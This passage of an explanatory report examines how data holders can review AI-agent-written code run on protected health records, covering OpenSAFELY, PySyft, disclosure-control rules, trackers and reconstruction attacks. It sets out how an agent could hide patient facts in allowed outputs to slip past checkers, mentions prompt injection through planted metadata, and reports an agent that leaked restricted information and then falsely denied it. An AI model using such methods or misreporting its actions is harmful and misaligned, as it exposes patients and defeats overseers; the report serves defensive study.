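# Reviewing agent-written code before it runs on sensitive data

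## How code is sent to protected data, and what counts as a leak

Hospitals, tax offices and statistical agencies hold records that researchers want to study but that the law forbids sharing freely. The older approach is to remove names, addresses and dates of birth and share a copy. OpenSAFELY, an English service for research on family doctors' records, considers that step necessary but not enough, because anyone who knows a few public facts about a celebrity could find that person's whole medical history in a file without names. The alternative is to leave the records in place and send the analysis program to them. The program runs inside a trusted research environment, a closed computer system from which only checked results, such as tables and charts, may leave. Many of these environments still let researchers view the records over a remote desktop, but in the stricter ones the person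 who writes the program never sees a real record.

AI agents, which plan and write code with little human direction, increasingly write the programs sent to protected data. The data holder, the body responsible for the records, can vet and train a human researcher and hold her to a signed agreement. It can't do these things with an agent in the same sense, so it has to rely more on inspecting the program and its results. Whether inspection is enough depends on what the inspectors can examine.

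### One registry and one approved question

Suppose, for example, that a registry covers 10,000 patients at 40 clinics. Each record includes the patient's clinic, age, admission and discharge dates, HIV status and many other fields. The data holder has approved only an analysis of how readmission within 30 days varies by clinic and age band (under 65, and 65 or over). The result is a table of 80 cells, each giving the percentage of patients readmitted within 30 days. Each cell covers 125 patients on average. The program needs only the clinic, age and dates, but it runs on the full records and could also read HIV status.

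The work then goes through these steps:

1. The data holder gives the agent a data description, which lists the fields and their codes, and a set of dummy records: invented rows with the same columns as the real ones.
2. The agent writes a program and tests it on the dummy rows.
3. The agent sends in the program together with its stated purpose. The two make up the submission.
4. A person or an automated tool inspects the submission. This is code review.
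5. The program runs on the 10,000 real records, inside the closed system and out of the agent's reach.
6. A person or a tool inspects the 80 percentages. This is the output check.
7. The data holder releases the table, asks for changes or refuses.

Real services merge some of these steps and skip others.

### OpenSAFELY: the people stand at the exit

OpenSAFELY began as a response to COVID-19. Nab, Schaffer and colleagues (2024), in *OpenSAFELY*, report that it covers the family-doctor records of more than 99% of the population of England. In January 2026, however, access to the records held by Optum, one of its two record suppliers, was on hold because there was no funding agreement. Researchers write one script in a purpose-built query language to select the patients and variables, and further scripts in R, Python or Stata to do the statistics. The service generates dummy data for testing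 independently of the real records, so, as Nab and colleagues point out, the dummy data does not reproduce the real relationships between variables. A program can therefore behave differently on dummy and real data, whether by accident or by design.

The researcher must first place the code on GitHub, a code-hosting site. When the researcher presses a button, the system runs the code remotely in the supplier's data centre and records the run in a public log. Automated tests confirm that the code runs without errors, but nobody has to read it first. Nab and colleagues list code review, by which they mean a colleague's check on the quality of the research, among the practices that the platform encourages but does not enforce. The code may stay private while the work is in progress, but researchers must make it public when they share their results, and no later than 12 months after running it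 on real data. This public scrutiny deters people with a reputation to protect, but it can come after the results have left the data centre.

The first compulsory human inspection is therefore the output check. According to the Bennett Institute (2025), the Oxford group that builds the service, researchers first view their results inside the secure environment through a tool named Airlock, then request the release of those they need. At least two trained people examine each request. They do not see the raw records, so they rely on information from the researcher. OpenSAFELY's *Requesting release of research outputs* asks for a description of every variable, the size of the population behind each output, the disclosure controls already applied, and any other tables that could reveal something when combined with the requested output. The checkers also compare the output with what OpenSAFELY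 approved for the project.

Checkers work quickly. The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) reports that, of 75 reviews checkers timed between August and October 2022, about 55% took less than ten minutes and about 95% less than thirty. The median request held five files. Reviews this short leave enough time to look for small counts and badly labelled columns, as the procedure requires, but hardly enough to reconstruct how a program arrived at each figure.

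Tables can also have at most 5,000 rows, and files can be at most 16 megabytes. These limits prevent bulk copies of records from getting out, but they do little to protect sensitive information that takes up little space. For example, the HIV status of all 10,000 patients in the registry, stored as one yes-or-no bit per patient, fits into 1,250 bytes.

It is not quite clear how far the output check is meant to stop deliberate leaks. OpenSAFELY's *Level 4 server* promises assurance that identifiable data does not leak "accidentally, or maliciously". The Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025) describes the checkers' own task more narrowly, as minimising the risk that summary results accidentally identify someone. The narrower description fits the information the checkers receive, most of which comes from the researcher whose work they are checking.

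### PySyft: the data holder approves each request

PySyft, open-source software from the non-profit OpenMined, has a person check code before it runs on protected data. The data holder, whom OpenMined calls the data owner, sets up a server and loads two versions of each dataset. OpenMined's *When data sharing is a Problem, PySyft 0.9 is the Solution* defines them as the real data, which stays private, and mock data, a public imitation useful only for writing code. Outside researchers develop a program on the mock version and submit it.

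OpenMined's tutorial *Part 4* follows one request from start to finish. A researcher named Rachel wants to train a simple classifier on breast cancer data and learn how accurate it is. Owen, the data owner, reads her project description and then her code, which is about a dozen lines long and returns two accuracy scores. He runs the code on the mock data and gets about 0.67 and 0.59, then runs it on the real data and gets 0.99 and 0.97. After both runs, he approves the request, and Rachel can fetch the two scores. OpenMined warns data owners to watch for malicious code, and the software shows a warning at each run that a user's code could be unsafe.

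Owen is in a much stronger position than an OpenSAFELY output checker because he has the code, the purpose, the real records and the real result on one screen. He could also recompute either accuracy with a program of his own, though the tutorial doesn't include that step. His advantage shrinks as programs get longer. Rachel's function takes a minute to read, but preparing health records for analysis can take thousands of lines of code, as Nab and colleagues note.

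Not every PySyft installation requires staff to read all the code. According to OpenMined's *PySyft*, the highest security setting lets no research code run on private data unless staff observe every line, but data owners can also have the software approve some requests automatically so that they don't have to read them. *Syft 0.5* (Hall, Cebere and colleagues, 2021) already described approval by hand or by a policy. In the quick-start example for *Syft-client*, a newer OpenMined library, the data owner approves a job with one command, and the example includes no step for opening the file first.

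The two services between them have five points at which someone or something could notice a leak.

| Inspection point | What the inspector has | What the inspector lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test before the run (OpenSAFELY) | The program and dummy records | Any view of what the program does with real values |
| Reading the code (PySyft) | The program, its purpose and its result on mock data | The real result, until the data owner runs the program |
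| Approval after a trial run (PySyft) | All of the above, the real result and the real records | An independent calculation, unless the data owner makes one |
| Output check (OpenSAFELY) | The results, the counts behind them, the researcher's explanation and the approved purpose | The real records |
| Public reading of the code (OpenSAFELY) | Every line, and a log of every run | The real records, and any power to recall a released table |

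OpenSAFELY's output checkers could look up the program, which is on GitHub, but the Bennett Institute's procedure has no step for this.

### What covert leakage is

Covert leakage occurs when an allowed output carries private information that isn't part of its stated purpose. An allowed output is any type of result that the rules allow to be released, such as a table, a coefficient or a chart. In the registry, a program could look up one patient's HIV status and adjust a chosen percentage so that its last digit is odd if the patient is positive and even if not. The released table would still show 80 believable readmission rates, but anyone who knew about the adjustment could work out the diagnosis from that digit.

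Ordinary accidental disclosure, by contrast, comes from the stated content of a table that contains exactly what the data holder asked for. Suppose one clinic has a single patient aged 65 or over. Its cell for that age group will show either 0% or 100%, so a neighbour who knows that she attends the clinic learns whether she went back to hospital. Output checkers look for this kind of disclosure, and minimum cell counts are meant to prevent it.

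An honest error makes the table wrong without leaking private information. If the agent counts readmissions within 31 days instead of the requested 30, some percentages will be too high, but no reader will learn anything new about a patient.

In a break-in, the program uses a route that no rule allows. It might open a network connection and copy out the HIV column, or take control of the server that runs it. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-31220* describes a flaw of this sort in PySyft 0.9.5 and earlier that let a user with few privileges run arbitrary commands on the server by submitting code. The remedies are patches and better isolation. Even perfect isolation would not stop the leak through odd and even digits, because the data holder itself releases the table that contains them.

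The definition of covert leakage does not depend on intent. An agent could cause it by accident, for instance by leaving patient-level values in the text of a chart file that displays only averages. The wider term in computer security is exfiltration, which covers more routes. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) uses "exfiltration" for any unauthorised transfer of sensitive data from one context to another, whether a model reveals the data accidentally or an attacker manipulates the system.

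Sending the code to the data removes most of the other routes for a leak. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents that work with data, lists six channels through which such an agent can leak data: the queries it builds, the results it retrieves, what it passes to its tools, its messages to other agents, its stored memory and its final answer. An agent that has seen only a data description and dummy rows has no real patient's HIV status to put into a message or a memory. The remaining routes are the program it sends in and the result that comes back.

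### Why the data holder cannot rely on the agent

Plain mistakes are the best documented reason, and two studies from University College London show what they look like in research data.

In *Agentic coding without the cloud*, Nixon, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested eight models that anyone can download and run locally. Local models matter here because governance rules usually forbid sending personal records to a cloud service. The test data came from Next Steps, a study that has followed young people in England from age 14 to 32. An agent received raw survey files, variable descriptions and detailed instructions, then wrote and reran R scripts until it had a clean dataset. It had to create 102 variables across 20 tasks. The team ran each task three times and compared the results cell by cell with a dataset prepared by experienced researchers. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, got an average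 of 87.9% of the variables in a task right and completed 75% of the tasks without a faulty variable.

The weaker models made errors that were hard to notice. For example, Ministral 3 14B coded a set of missing values as "1" instead of "-1". Its scripts ran without warnings and its variables looked well formed, but in a later regression the error changed the estimated link between paid work at 19 and income at 32 from −£38.64 to +£10.60. Only the cell-by-cell comparison with a finished dataset revealed the error, and a data holder who receives a new analysis has no such dataset.

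The agent in that test could open the real survey records as it wrote code, unlike the agent in the registry example. OpenSAFELY can publish its users' code without a privacy check because they write it using only dummy data. An agent inside the closed system could copy a patient's diagnosis into the program as a constant, so its code would need a privacy check before leaving. In a guest article for DARE UK, a British research-data programme, the same researchers urge trusted research environments to offer local models inside their own systems. One of them works at the UK Longitudinal Linkage Collaboration (UK LLC), but its May 2026 policy forbids researchers to bring pre-trained models into its environment or to take any AI model out, subject to continuing review.

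The other study, *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026), is a pilot in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 a public, de-identified dataset on 7,802 eyes treated for macular degeneration, which already had a validated analysis, and ran the agent 27 times. In nine runs the agent drafted a statistical plan, and all nine plans chose the right framework, but the code was worse than the plans. All six runs in two of the agent's three operating modes wrongly excluded the same 184 of 5,978 eyes, because the code used a strict inequality where the reference analysis did not. When the researchers supplied a finished plan, the cohort size was correct in every completed run, but the agent repeatedly included the number of injections in a model even though the plan excluded it and gave reasons. In one run,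 an error in how the code divided time periods raised a measure of predictive accuracy from 0.749 to 0.867, and nothing in the output revealed the error. The researchers want experts to inspect the formulas and eligibility rules in the code as well as the headline results.

This evidence supports reading the code to look for leaks, since the results alone hid the faults. But it also shows that honest agents regularly produce odd filters and misplaced boundaries, so an odd filter is weak evidence of a leak. A program that dropped a few patients because of their HIV status could be mistaken for another boundary error. Asking the same agent twice and comparing what it produces does not help much either, because six independent runs can lose the same 184 eyes.

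The second reason for distrust is that an outsider can plant instructions in something the agent reads. *Agents That Know Too Much* cites work in which untrusted data and tools hijacked an agent into passing on what it saw, and *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) lists planted table content and poisoned metadata among the methods of attack. Dummy rows protect the agent from text planted in the real records, but not from anything planted in the data descriptions, code lists and software packages that an agent outside the closed system spends its time reading.

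The agent might also pursue aims of its own, though direct evidence for this is harder to interpret. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent handling a shop refund recognised that the case needed a supervisor because of an internal risk flag. The agent then disclosed the risk information that only the supervisor should have seen, and falsely reported that it had not. Confusion would explain this as well as a hidden aim would. Either way, the agent's account of its actions was worthless as evidence, and a submission's stated purpose is the same kind of account. According to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in August 2026 that agents can carry out unintended or unsanctioned activity, and advised organisations to limit agents' access and keep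 the means to shut them down.

The field of AI control designs safeguards that are meant to hold even if a model works against its operators. *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (2025) applies this idea to company data by having the platform carry out every read and write, so the agent never touches the storage. In *Using AI agents effectively without trusting them*, which is about government work, Linacre (2026) prefers to give agents only code that is already public, but accepts that some tasks need more. Apart from the table that comes back, what the registry's agent sees comes close to that standard, because a data description and invented rows need not contain secrets.

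The leak could be meant for any of several readers. The agent may receive the table in order to write up the findings, and it could decode the leak because it wrote the program. The agent's user may have asked for the leak. An outsider who planted the instructions could read it without any special access if a journal publishes the table. In OpenSAFELY, the researcher views the results in Airlock before the output checkers do. The service forbids sharing unreleased results, even by word of mouth, but a message meant for that researcher would arrive before the output check begins.

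## Rules that decide which results may leave

Output checkers apply statistical disclosure control, the rules and methods statistical offices use to stop published results from revealing facts about individuals. These offices traditionally concentrated on tables and on records they prepared for release. Researchers also produce regressions, survival curves and odds ratios, and *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking* (Ritchie, 2023) is meant to cover all of these. Many of the ideas British output checkers use come from Felix Ritchie, an economist at the University of the West of England.

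### Small cells and dominant patients

The minimum cell count, or threshold, is the smallest number of people that a released figure may describe. A figure about one person reveals that person's value. If it covers two people, either can subtract their own value and learn the other's. With three, nobody can do this alone, so the textbook minimum is 3. According to Ritchie, most organisations now require 5 or 10, partly as a margin for error and partly because someone could subtract one permitted table from another.

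Suppose the registry's data holder sets the minimum at 10, and clinic 17 has these figures:

| Clinic 17 | Under 65 | 65 or over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 121 | 3 | 124 |
| Readmitted within 30 days | 23 | 2 | 25 |

The cell for older patients covers only 3 people, so the data holder withholds it (primary suppression). This is not enough, because a reader can subtract 121 from 124 and 23 from 25 and learn that two of the three older patients went back to hospital. The data holder must therefore also withhold the cell for younger patients (secondary suppression), although 121 is far above the minimum. Publishing percentages instead of counts would not help, because anyone who has the patient numbers can turn 19.0% and 20.2% back into 23 and 25 patients.

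If the table also included totals for each age band across all 40 clinics, a reader could subtract the other 39 clinics' counts from the total for older patients and recover the hidden count of 3. To prevent that, the data holder has to blank both cells of a second clinic as well, so protecting three patients means blanking four cells.

Ritchie does not generally recommend secondary suppression for research. It suits statistical offices, which publish a predictable set of tables, but researchers find it hard to do properly in large tables and dislike losing harmless figures. British training courses teach them to redesign the categories first, for instance by merging clinic 17 with a neighbouring clinic. Rounding is another option. In its *Review process for release requests*, OpenSAFELY tells researchers to remove counts of 7 or fewer, round the rest, and calculate percentages from the rounded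 counts.

Large cells can be revealing too. If all 15 older patients at a clinic returned to hospital, the cell would meet the minimum, but a neighbour could still learn from it what happened to each of them. Checkers call this class disclosure, and they look at cells of 0% and 100% separately. Some of these cells are harmless because everyone would expect them, such as 0% with cancer of an organ among people born without it.

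Totals and averages carry a further risk called dominance, in which one person accounts for most of the figure. Suppose the registry releases the total number of days that a clinic's 12 older patients spent in hospital. One patient spent 300 days there, another spent 25, and the other ten spent 15 combined, for a total of 340. The second patient can subtract her own 25 days from the total and estimate the first patient's stay at 315 days, which is only 5% too high.

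Two tests detect this. Both order the values from the largest, x₁, to the smallest, x_N.

- The p% test requires (x₃ + … + x_N) / x₁ to exceed a set level, such as 10%. Here it is 15/300, or 5%, so the total fails.
- The NK test requires the few largest values to make up less than a set share of the total, such as 90% for the top two. Here they make up 325/340, or about 96%, so the total fails again.

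The tests can disagree. In one of Ritchie's examples, the two largest of 20 values are £2,301 and £624, and the other 18 add up to £300. That £300 is 13% of the largest value, which passes the first test, but the top two values make up about 91% of the total, which fails the second. A published total doesn't show whether one person dominates it, so a checker needs the underlying values or someone's assurance about them.

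### "Safe" and "unsafe" statistics

Checkers don't have time to work out the risk of every number from scratch, so Ritchie sorts statistics by their mathematical form. "Unsafe" statistics, such as counts, means, medians and maxima, need a check each time. "Safe" statistics, such as regression coefficients, standard deviations and the results of hypothesis tests, have a form that makes recovering a person's value very unlikely, whatever the data. They can leave after a brief administrative check, which gives checkers more time for the rest. The guide sorts just over a hundred statistics into 14 classes, and 77 of them fall into two of the safe classes, hypothesis tests and coefficients.

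Ritchie, in *Operationalising ‘safe statistics’*, justifies the division by looking at what happens when one more person joins the data. With a total, the new figure minus the old one is exactly that person's value. The coefficients of a linear regression come from the formula

β̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

where y lists everyone's outcomes and X lists everyone's explanatory variables, such as age. An extra person changes both XᵀX and Xᵀy, so the difference between the old and new coefficients mixes her values with everybody else's.

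Two checks remain for regressions. The residual degrees of freedom (the number of observations minus the number of coefficients) should be at least 10 or so. The model should also not be saturated. A model is saturated when every explanatory variable is a category and the model includes every combination of them. Its coefficients are then a table of averages in another form.

"Safe" is thus a judgement about what is likely. Ritchie accepts that exceptions exist in theory, but thinks a genuine researcher would have to be "both extraordinarily incompetent and energetic" to fail the two checks.

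### A regression that gives one patient away

One of the exceptions can occur in competent work and takes little effort to create. It is a variable that equals one for a single patient and zero for everybody else. Fitting the regression minimizes the total squared error. This variable's coefficient affects only that patient's prediction, so the best value is the one that makes her predicted outcome exactly equal her real outcome.

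Suppose a program predicts readmission (1 for yes, 0 for no) from age and from a variable that picks out one 60-year-old woman. The released coefficients are 0.05 for the constant, 0.002 for each year of age and 0.83 for the special variable. Anyone who knows her age can add them up:

0.05 + 60 × 0.002 + 0.83 = 1.00

A regression can pass the checks on degrees of freedom and saturation and still reveal whether one patient went back to hospital. In this example, the variable `special` is 1 for that patient and 0 for everyone else, so the model fits her outcome exactly. The intercept and her age term add up to 0.17, and the `special` coefficient is 0.83. The sum is 1, which means she went back to hospital. If she had not, the coefficient would have been −0.17 and the sum would have been zero. The regression passes both checks because it uses 10,000 patients and three coefficients, which leaves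 9,997 degrees of freedom, and it isn't saturated because age is entered as a number rather than as categories. Fifty such variables would expose fifty patients and still leave 9,948 degrees of freedom.

Ritchie sets this case aside because an intruder would have to know that only one patient has the value one, and would also need her values on all the other variables. Nothing in the printed results indicates that the variable describes one person. This is a good answer if the intruder is a stranger reading a journal article, but it fails if the intruder wrote the program. An agent knows what the variable means because it defined it, and it can select the patient without having seen any records, using facts it already has, such as her age, clinic and admission date.

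Ritchie also acknowledges that someone could deliberately build a regression to disclose a chosen value, and calls this a potential concern for remote job systems that release regressions automatically. Users of a remote job system send in code and receive results without seeing the data, as the registry's agent does.

### Hard rules or rules of thumb

A rules-based service applies fixed limits, such as a minimum count of 10, and doesn't negotiate exceptions. Researchers know in advance what will be allowed, checkers need little statistical skill, and software can do most of the checking. DataSHIELD, a system that lets researchers analyse records only through a restricted set of commands, works this way, normally without human output checks. But any fixed limit blocks some harmless results and lets through some harmful ones.

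In a principles-based service, the minimum of 10 is a rule of thumb. A researcher can ask for an exception if the output reveals nobody's information, the detail matters to the research, and she seldom makes such requests. The checker can also require a higher minimum for sensitive records. Ritchie prefers this approach because it lets checkers spend their effort on the cases that need it. The default can also be strict, since a researcher with a good reason can get an exception. In the breakdown he uses, about 90% of requests are routine, 9% need some judgement and 1% involve something new. He adds that most services that call themselves rules-based make exceptions anyway, which is inefficient and leaves researchers uncertain.

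A service can adapt its rules considerably. Ritchie describes a case in which a researcher needed a great many tables, so the service doubled the minimum from 10 to 20 and checked the program instead of every table. This seems sensible with a known researcher, but the check then depends entirely on reading the code.

Hard rules look better for agents. The exception procedure works because a person who asks too often, or with bad reasons, loses the checker's goodwill. An agent can easily write fluent justifications for a thousand requests, and "seldom" is hard to define when each run may count as a new requester. Hard rules leave nothing to argue about, although an agent that knows them can write a program that satisfies them all.

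### What ACRO and SACRO do

ACRO is a free software package that runs these checks while the researcher works. It belongs to SACRO (Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs), a British project in which OpenSAFELY took part. *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs*, by Preen, Albashir and colleagues, describes how it works. The researcher puts "acro" in front of an ordinary command, such as the one that makes a table. The package produces the table, counts the people behind each cell, runs the two dominance tests and marks the cells that fail. It can also blank those cells if the researcher or the service switches this on. By default it requires 10 people per cell and 10 residual degrees of freedom, and it treats zeros as disclosive. Each output goes into a report with a verdict of pass, fail or review. The checker opens the report in a viewer that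 highlights problem cells in red and can show the relevant code.

A person still makes the decision. Preen and colleagues stress that a "pass" means only that the output met a minimum set of tests. Statistics that the package doesn't support go to the checker without automatic analysis, and so do requests for exceptions. The package doesn't compare one table with another. When it blanks cells in a pivot table, it recalculates the totals without them. This would solve clinic 17's problem within that table, but the package wouldn't detect a second table that contained the original totals.

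The package tests a regression's degrees of freedom, so the regression that exposes the 60-year-old woman would pass with 9,997. Preen and colleagues plan to add a minimum sample size for regressions on categories, which should catch a variable based on only one patient.

ACRO runs inside the researcher's program and tests whatever data the program passes to it. If the program has already altered the readmission column, ACRO will count 125 patients in the cell and pass the false percentage. This isn't a defect in a tool for researchers who want to follow the rules, but it means that an untrusted agent's program shouldn't run the checks.

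SACRO's *Consensus Statement on the use of Automation when Checking the Disclosure Risk* (2023) sets out what British data services and members of the public wanted from automated checking tools. Its signatories want people to keep a key role, and they want robust tests in research environments across the UK, on varied data, before anyone adopts a system. They ask services to monitor the error rates of both humans and machines, and to give staff clear guidance and training. They also say each service should choose how much risk it accepts, including how many people check each output. Two people typically do this now, and a service could cut this to one for outputs that the software has graded green, amber or red.

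Some of those consulted worried that checkers would concentrate less once they saw a green report. This worry is well founded when the agent is untrusted, because a table with a message hidden in its digits breaks no disclosure rule and would normally be marked green.

### How reliable the human checkers are

We found no published figure for how often output checkers miss a disclosure or how often two checkers disagree. OpenSAFELY is well placed to measure disagreement, since two people grade every file independently and the service tracks each request. OpenSAFELY reports that unrounded counts account for about 30% of its rejections, missing context for 25%, small counts that researchers failed to remove properly for 20%, and missing underlying data and unsupported file types for 10% each. This breakdown excludes researchers' mistakes that both checkers missed.

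The closest thing to a measurement is an exam question that Ritchie describes from the output-checking course, in which a researcher submits three wage regressions. The second contains only sex, ethnicity and the combination of the two, so it is saturated, and its coefficients give the average wages of four groups. The "vast majority" of candidates missed this. It was only one question, and Ritchie gives no exact number, but saturation is one of the two faults that checkers should look for in any regression. A variable that singles out one patient would be harder to spot, because it could have an ordinary name and the model would look normal.

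Training can't easily supply an error rate either. OpenSAFELY's checkers must pass a formal assessment, which the Bennett Institute's *The Opensafely Output Checking Service* (2023) describes as mock requests and an essay-style question. But Safe Researcher Training's *Output checking for practitioners* (2024) tells trainees that the important part of its exercises is the reasoning behind a decision, not necessarily the decision itself. That makes sense for work that depends on judgement, but it also means two good checkers can disagree without either having made an obvious mistake.

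### The assumption of a cooperative researcher

All these rules assume that the researcher is acting in good faith, as Ritchie openly acknowledges. Output checking is meant to catch poor statistics and honest mistakes. It does not cover a researcher who falsifies results to smuggle out private facts, because such falsification "probably can't be detected" and because vetting should have kept her out. A checker who distrusts a researcher should report her to the manager.

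Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues also point out, in *Machine learning models in trusted research environments*, that most users have no reason to hide records in a table because they can already see them. Users of remote job systems do have a theoretical reason, but the article considers the practical risk small because a check of the code would expose the attempt. That depends on how much code review can establish. The article reports no evidence of such misuse with ordinary statistics, and treats trained models as a greater concern because they can hold much more information.

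The lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it seems if falsification probably can't be detected. It is still quite plausible that accredited researchers almost never do this, since they would risk their careers for very little. But this explanation depends on facts about people, most of which don't hold for an agent.

Training carries over best to agents, because an agent can learn the rules as well as any researcher. An honest agent will then submit fewer small cells, but a dishonest one can use the same knowledge to stay just inside the limits, since ACRO's default settings are public.

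Identity checks and sanctions work only partly for agent-written code. A service can record which user's account sent a program and suspend that user, which gives users a reason to supervise their agents. But the user may never have read the program, and if an outsider hijacked the agent, the user is also a victim. Suspending the user also doesn't affect other copies of the same model working for other users.

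The registry's agent can't see the data by design. It can learn a patient's HIV status only through an output, so the argument from incentives is reversed, and the agent has a reason to hide data in its outputs. OpenSAFELY's researchers don't see the raw records either, but they are all accredited and have something to lose. Ritchie and colleagues regard hiding data in ordinary statistics as a lot of work for little reward, but the work is trivial for a coding agent.

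Thresholds, dominance tests and suppression work without the cooperation of the program's author, as long as the data holder's own software counts the original records. That software can find and withhold a cell of 3 patients just as easily when the author is dishonest.

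## Private facts from combined answers

Thresholds, dominance tests and suppression mostly work on one output at a time. Combining several answers, known as composition, can reveal private facts that no single answer reveals. An agent can leak data this way even if every program does exactly what its stated purpose describes and every table is correct.

### Subtracting one table from another

Suppose clinic 9 in the registry has 212 patients, 31 of whom went back to hospital within 30 days. The agent gets these figures in an approved table. A week later, it submits a second program that repeats the analysis without the patients admitted on 3 March. The program's stated purpose says the clinic changed its record system that day. The new figures are 211 and 30, so the clinic admitted one patient on 3 March, and that patient went back to hospital within 30 days. Anyone who sees both tables and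 knows a woman admitted there that day can tell that she had to return. Both tables pass a minimum count of 10 because each covers more than 200 people.

A reviewer who reads the second program will probably find nothing wrong with it, because researchers often repeat an analysis without doubtful records to see whether the result holds. The leak is visible only when someone compares the two tables. ACRO doesn't make this comparison, and OpenSAFELY's checkers rely on the researcher to name related tables.

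One submission can contain many such pairs. The jackknife, a standard method for estimating uncertainty, recalculates a figure once for each patient, leaving that patient out. For clinic 9, leaving out a patient who returned to hospital gives a rate of 30/211, or 14.2%, and leaving out one who didn't gives 31/211, or 14.7%. A program that released all 212 rates in a recognisable order would reveal whether each patient returned to hospital.

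### Trackers

Raising the minimum count does not solve the problem, as Denning, Denning and Schwartz showed in *The Tracker* in 1979. They considered a database of n people that gives exact counts and sums for any group the user describes, if the group has between k and n − k members. The upper limit is necessary because a user could otherwise find one person's value by subtracting the total for everyone else from the total for everyone.

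The trick with clinic 9 is what they call an individual tracker, a method they credit to an earlier researcher, Schlörer. It starts from a description that fits one person and splits it into two parts, A (clinic 9) and B (admitted on 3 March). For any count or sum q,

q(A and B) = q(A) − q(A but not B)

The database would refuse the request on the left, which is about one person, but answer both requests on the right. The method works for amounts as well as counts. In one of their examples, a college has 12 staff and students, and the database refuses requests about fewer than two of them. The five women earn $90,000 in total. The four who are not computer science professors earn $75,000 in total, so the only female computer science professor earns $15,000.

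An individual tracker works for one person, and the questioner has to find a new one for each target. A general tracker works for everybody. It is any group T with between 2k and n − 2k members. In the registry, with 10,000 patients and a minimum of 10, any group of 20 to 9,980 patients will do, such as all the men. The formula for a target group C that is too small to ask about is

q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − q(everyone)

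The sum counts the people in C twice because they belong to both large groups, and everyone else once because they belong to only one. Subtracting the total for everyone, which the questioner can get by adding q(T) and q(not T), leaves the total for C.

Suppose 1,500 patients were readmitted to hospital, 760 men and 740 others. An agent can use that total and two other counts to find out whether one particular woman was readmitted. The number of readmissions among "men, or this patient" is 761, and the number among "patients who are not men, or this patient" is 740. These add up to 1,501, one more than the total, so she was readmitted. Every group in this calculation has thousands of members.

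General trackers can exist until k exceeds a quarter of the database, or 2,500 patients here. Denning and colleagues also describe a version with two overlapping groups that can work until k reaches a third. A minimum that high would rule out the registry's approved table, whose cells average 125 patients. Trackers are also easy to find. Schlörer found that ten or fewer characteristics singled out 98 of 100 randomly chosen records in a medical database. Someone who knows ten facts about a patient needs at most about 2¹⁰, or 1,024, requests to find an individual tracker if one exists. A questioner can often find a general tracker by guessing.

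One of the remedies they list suits the registry quite well. The data holder divides the patients into fixed blocks and answers only about whole blocks. Subtracting one answer from another can then isolate a block but never a person within it. If the blocks are the 80 combinations of clinic and age band, and the data holder merges any that are too small, the agent can't make the request that leaves out the patients from 3 March. But the agent also can't define its own groups, and that ability is much of the reason for letting it write programs. As with thresholds, the data holder's own software would have to enforce the blocks.

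### Why small errors don't help

Rounding to the nearest 5 would have hidden the patient at clinic 9, because both tables would then show 210 patients and 30 readmissions. But in 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that small errors don't protect a dataset from someone who can ask enough questions. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* presents their result as the precise form of a principle from a textbook by Dwork and Roth, that "overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy".

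In this setting, each of n people has one secret bit, such as 1 for readmitted and 0 for not. The questioner names a group and receives the number of ones in it, with an error of at most E. The questioner knows who belongs to each group and tries to rebuild the whole list of bits. An attack succeeds if the rebuilt list is right for nearly everyone.

With four patients, A, B, C and D, and exact answers, this takes a few lines. Suppose the data holder answers only about groups of three:

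- A + B + C = 2
- A + B + D = 1
- A + C + D = 2
- B + C + D = 1

Each patient appears in three of the four groups, so the answers add up to three times the total. They add up to 6, so the total is 2. D is the total minus the first answer, 2 − 2 = 0. Likewise, C = 2 − 1 = 1, B = 2 − 2 = 0 and A = 2 − 1 = 1. Anyone who has the four answers can therefore work out that A and C went back to hospital, although no answer was about fewer than three people.

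Now suppose the data holder changes the first answer from 2 to 3. The equations no longer have an exact solution, but there are only 16 possible lists of four bits, and the questioner can try them all. The true list misses one answer by 1, while every other list misses by at least 2 in total, so the true list is still the best fit.

The same idea works for any number of people if the questioner asks about every possible group. Suppose the questioner finds a list that fits every answer to within E, and m patients are 1 on the true list but 0 on this one. The true count for that group is m, but their count on the questioner's list is 0. The answer has to be within E of both numbers, so m is at most 2E. The same argument applies to mistakes in the other direction, so the list is wrong about at most 4E patients. Rounding to the nearest 5 creates an error of at most 2, so at most 8 patients out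 of 10,000 would be wrong.

Nobody can ask 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ questions, so the more important part of the theorem concerns attacks that use far fewer. Dinur and Nissim showed that asking about roughly n(log n)² random groups is enough if the errors are well below √n. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, then finds a list that fits the answers. Later attacks need only about n questions.

The square root comes from the way random differences add up. Suppose a candidate list is wrong about 1,000 of the registry's patients, half of them in each direction. A random group contains about half of these mistakes, and mistakes in opposite directions mostly cancel out, so the candidate's prediction for the group typically misses the true count by about √(1,000/4), or 16. Rounding can explain a miss of only 2, so one question will usually expose this candidate, and each further question is another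 chance to expose any that survived. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ candidates, but the number of questions needed to eliminate the bad ones grows only in proportion to the exponent. If the errors in the answers were around √10,000 = 100 instead, they could hide a miss of 16.

For this to work, the registry would need to release about 10,000 numbers, or 125 tables of 80 cells each. A minimum count wouldn't prevent it, since a random half of the registry has about 5,000 patients. Random groups may not look suspicious either, because researchers routinely split data at random to test a model. But the agent has to know which patients are in each group, for instance by having the program assign them with a formula based on age, clinic and admission date. A reviewer might well ask why the program doesn't use an ordinary random split.

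Errors of about 100 would be tolerable in a count of 5,000 but would make a count of 125 useless. The data holder can add less noise if it answers fewer questions. This is the reason for a privacy budget, which limits how much all the answers together may reveal.

### The 2010 US census

The US Census Bureau ran the largest test of reconstruction on real tables, using its own publications. The 2010 census counted 308,745,538 people and produced more than 150 billion statistics, or nearly 500 per person. Many of these statistics described single census blocks, the smallest areas on the census map, and some blocks had only one resident. Before making the tables, the Bureau had swapped some households' records between places. It regarded the swapped file as confidential but assumed that tables made from it were safe.

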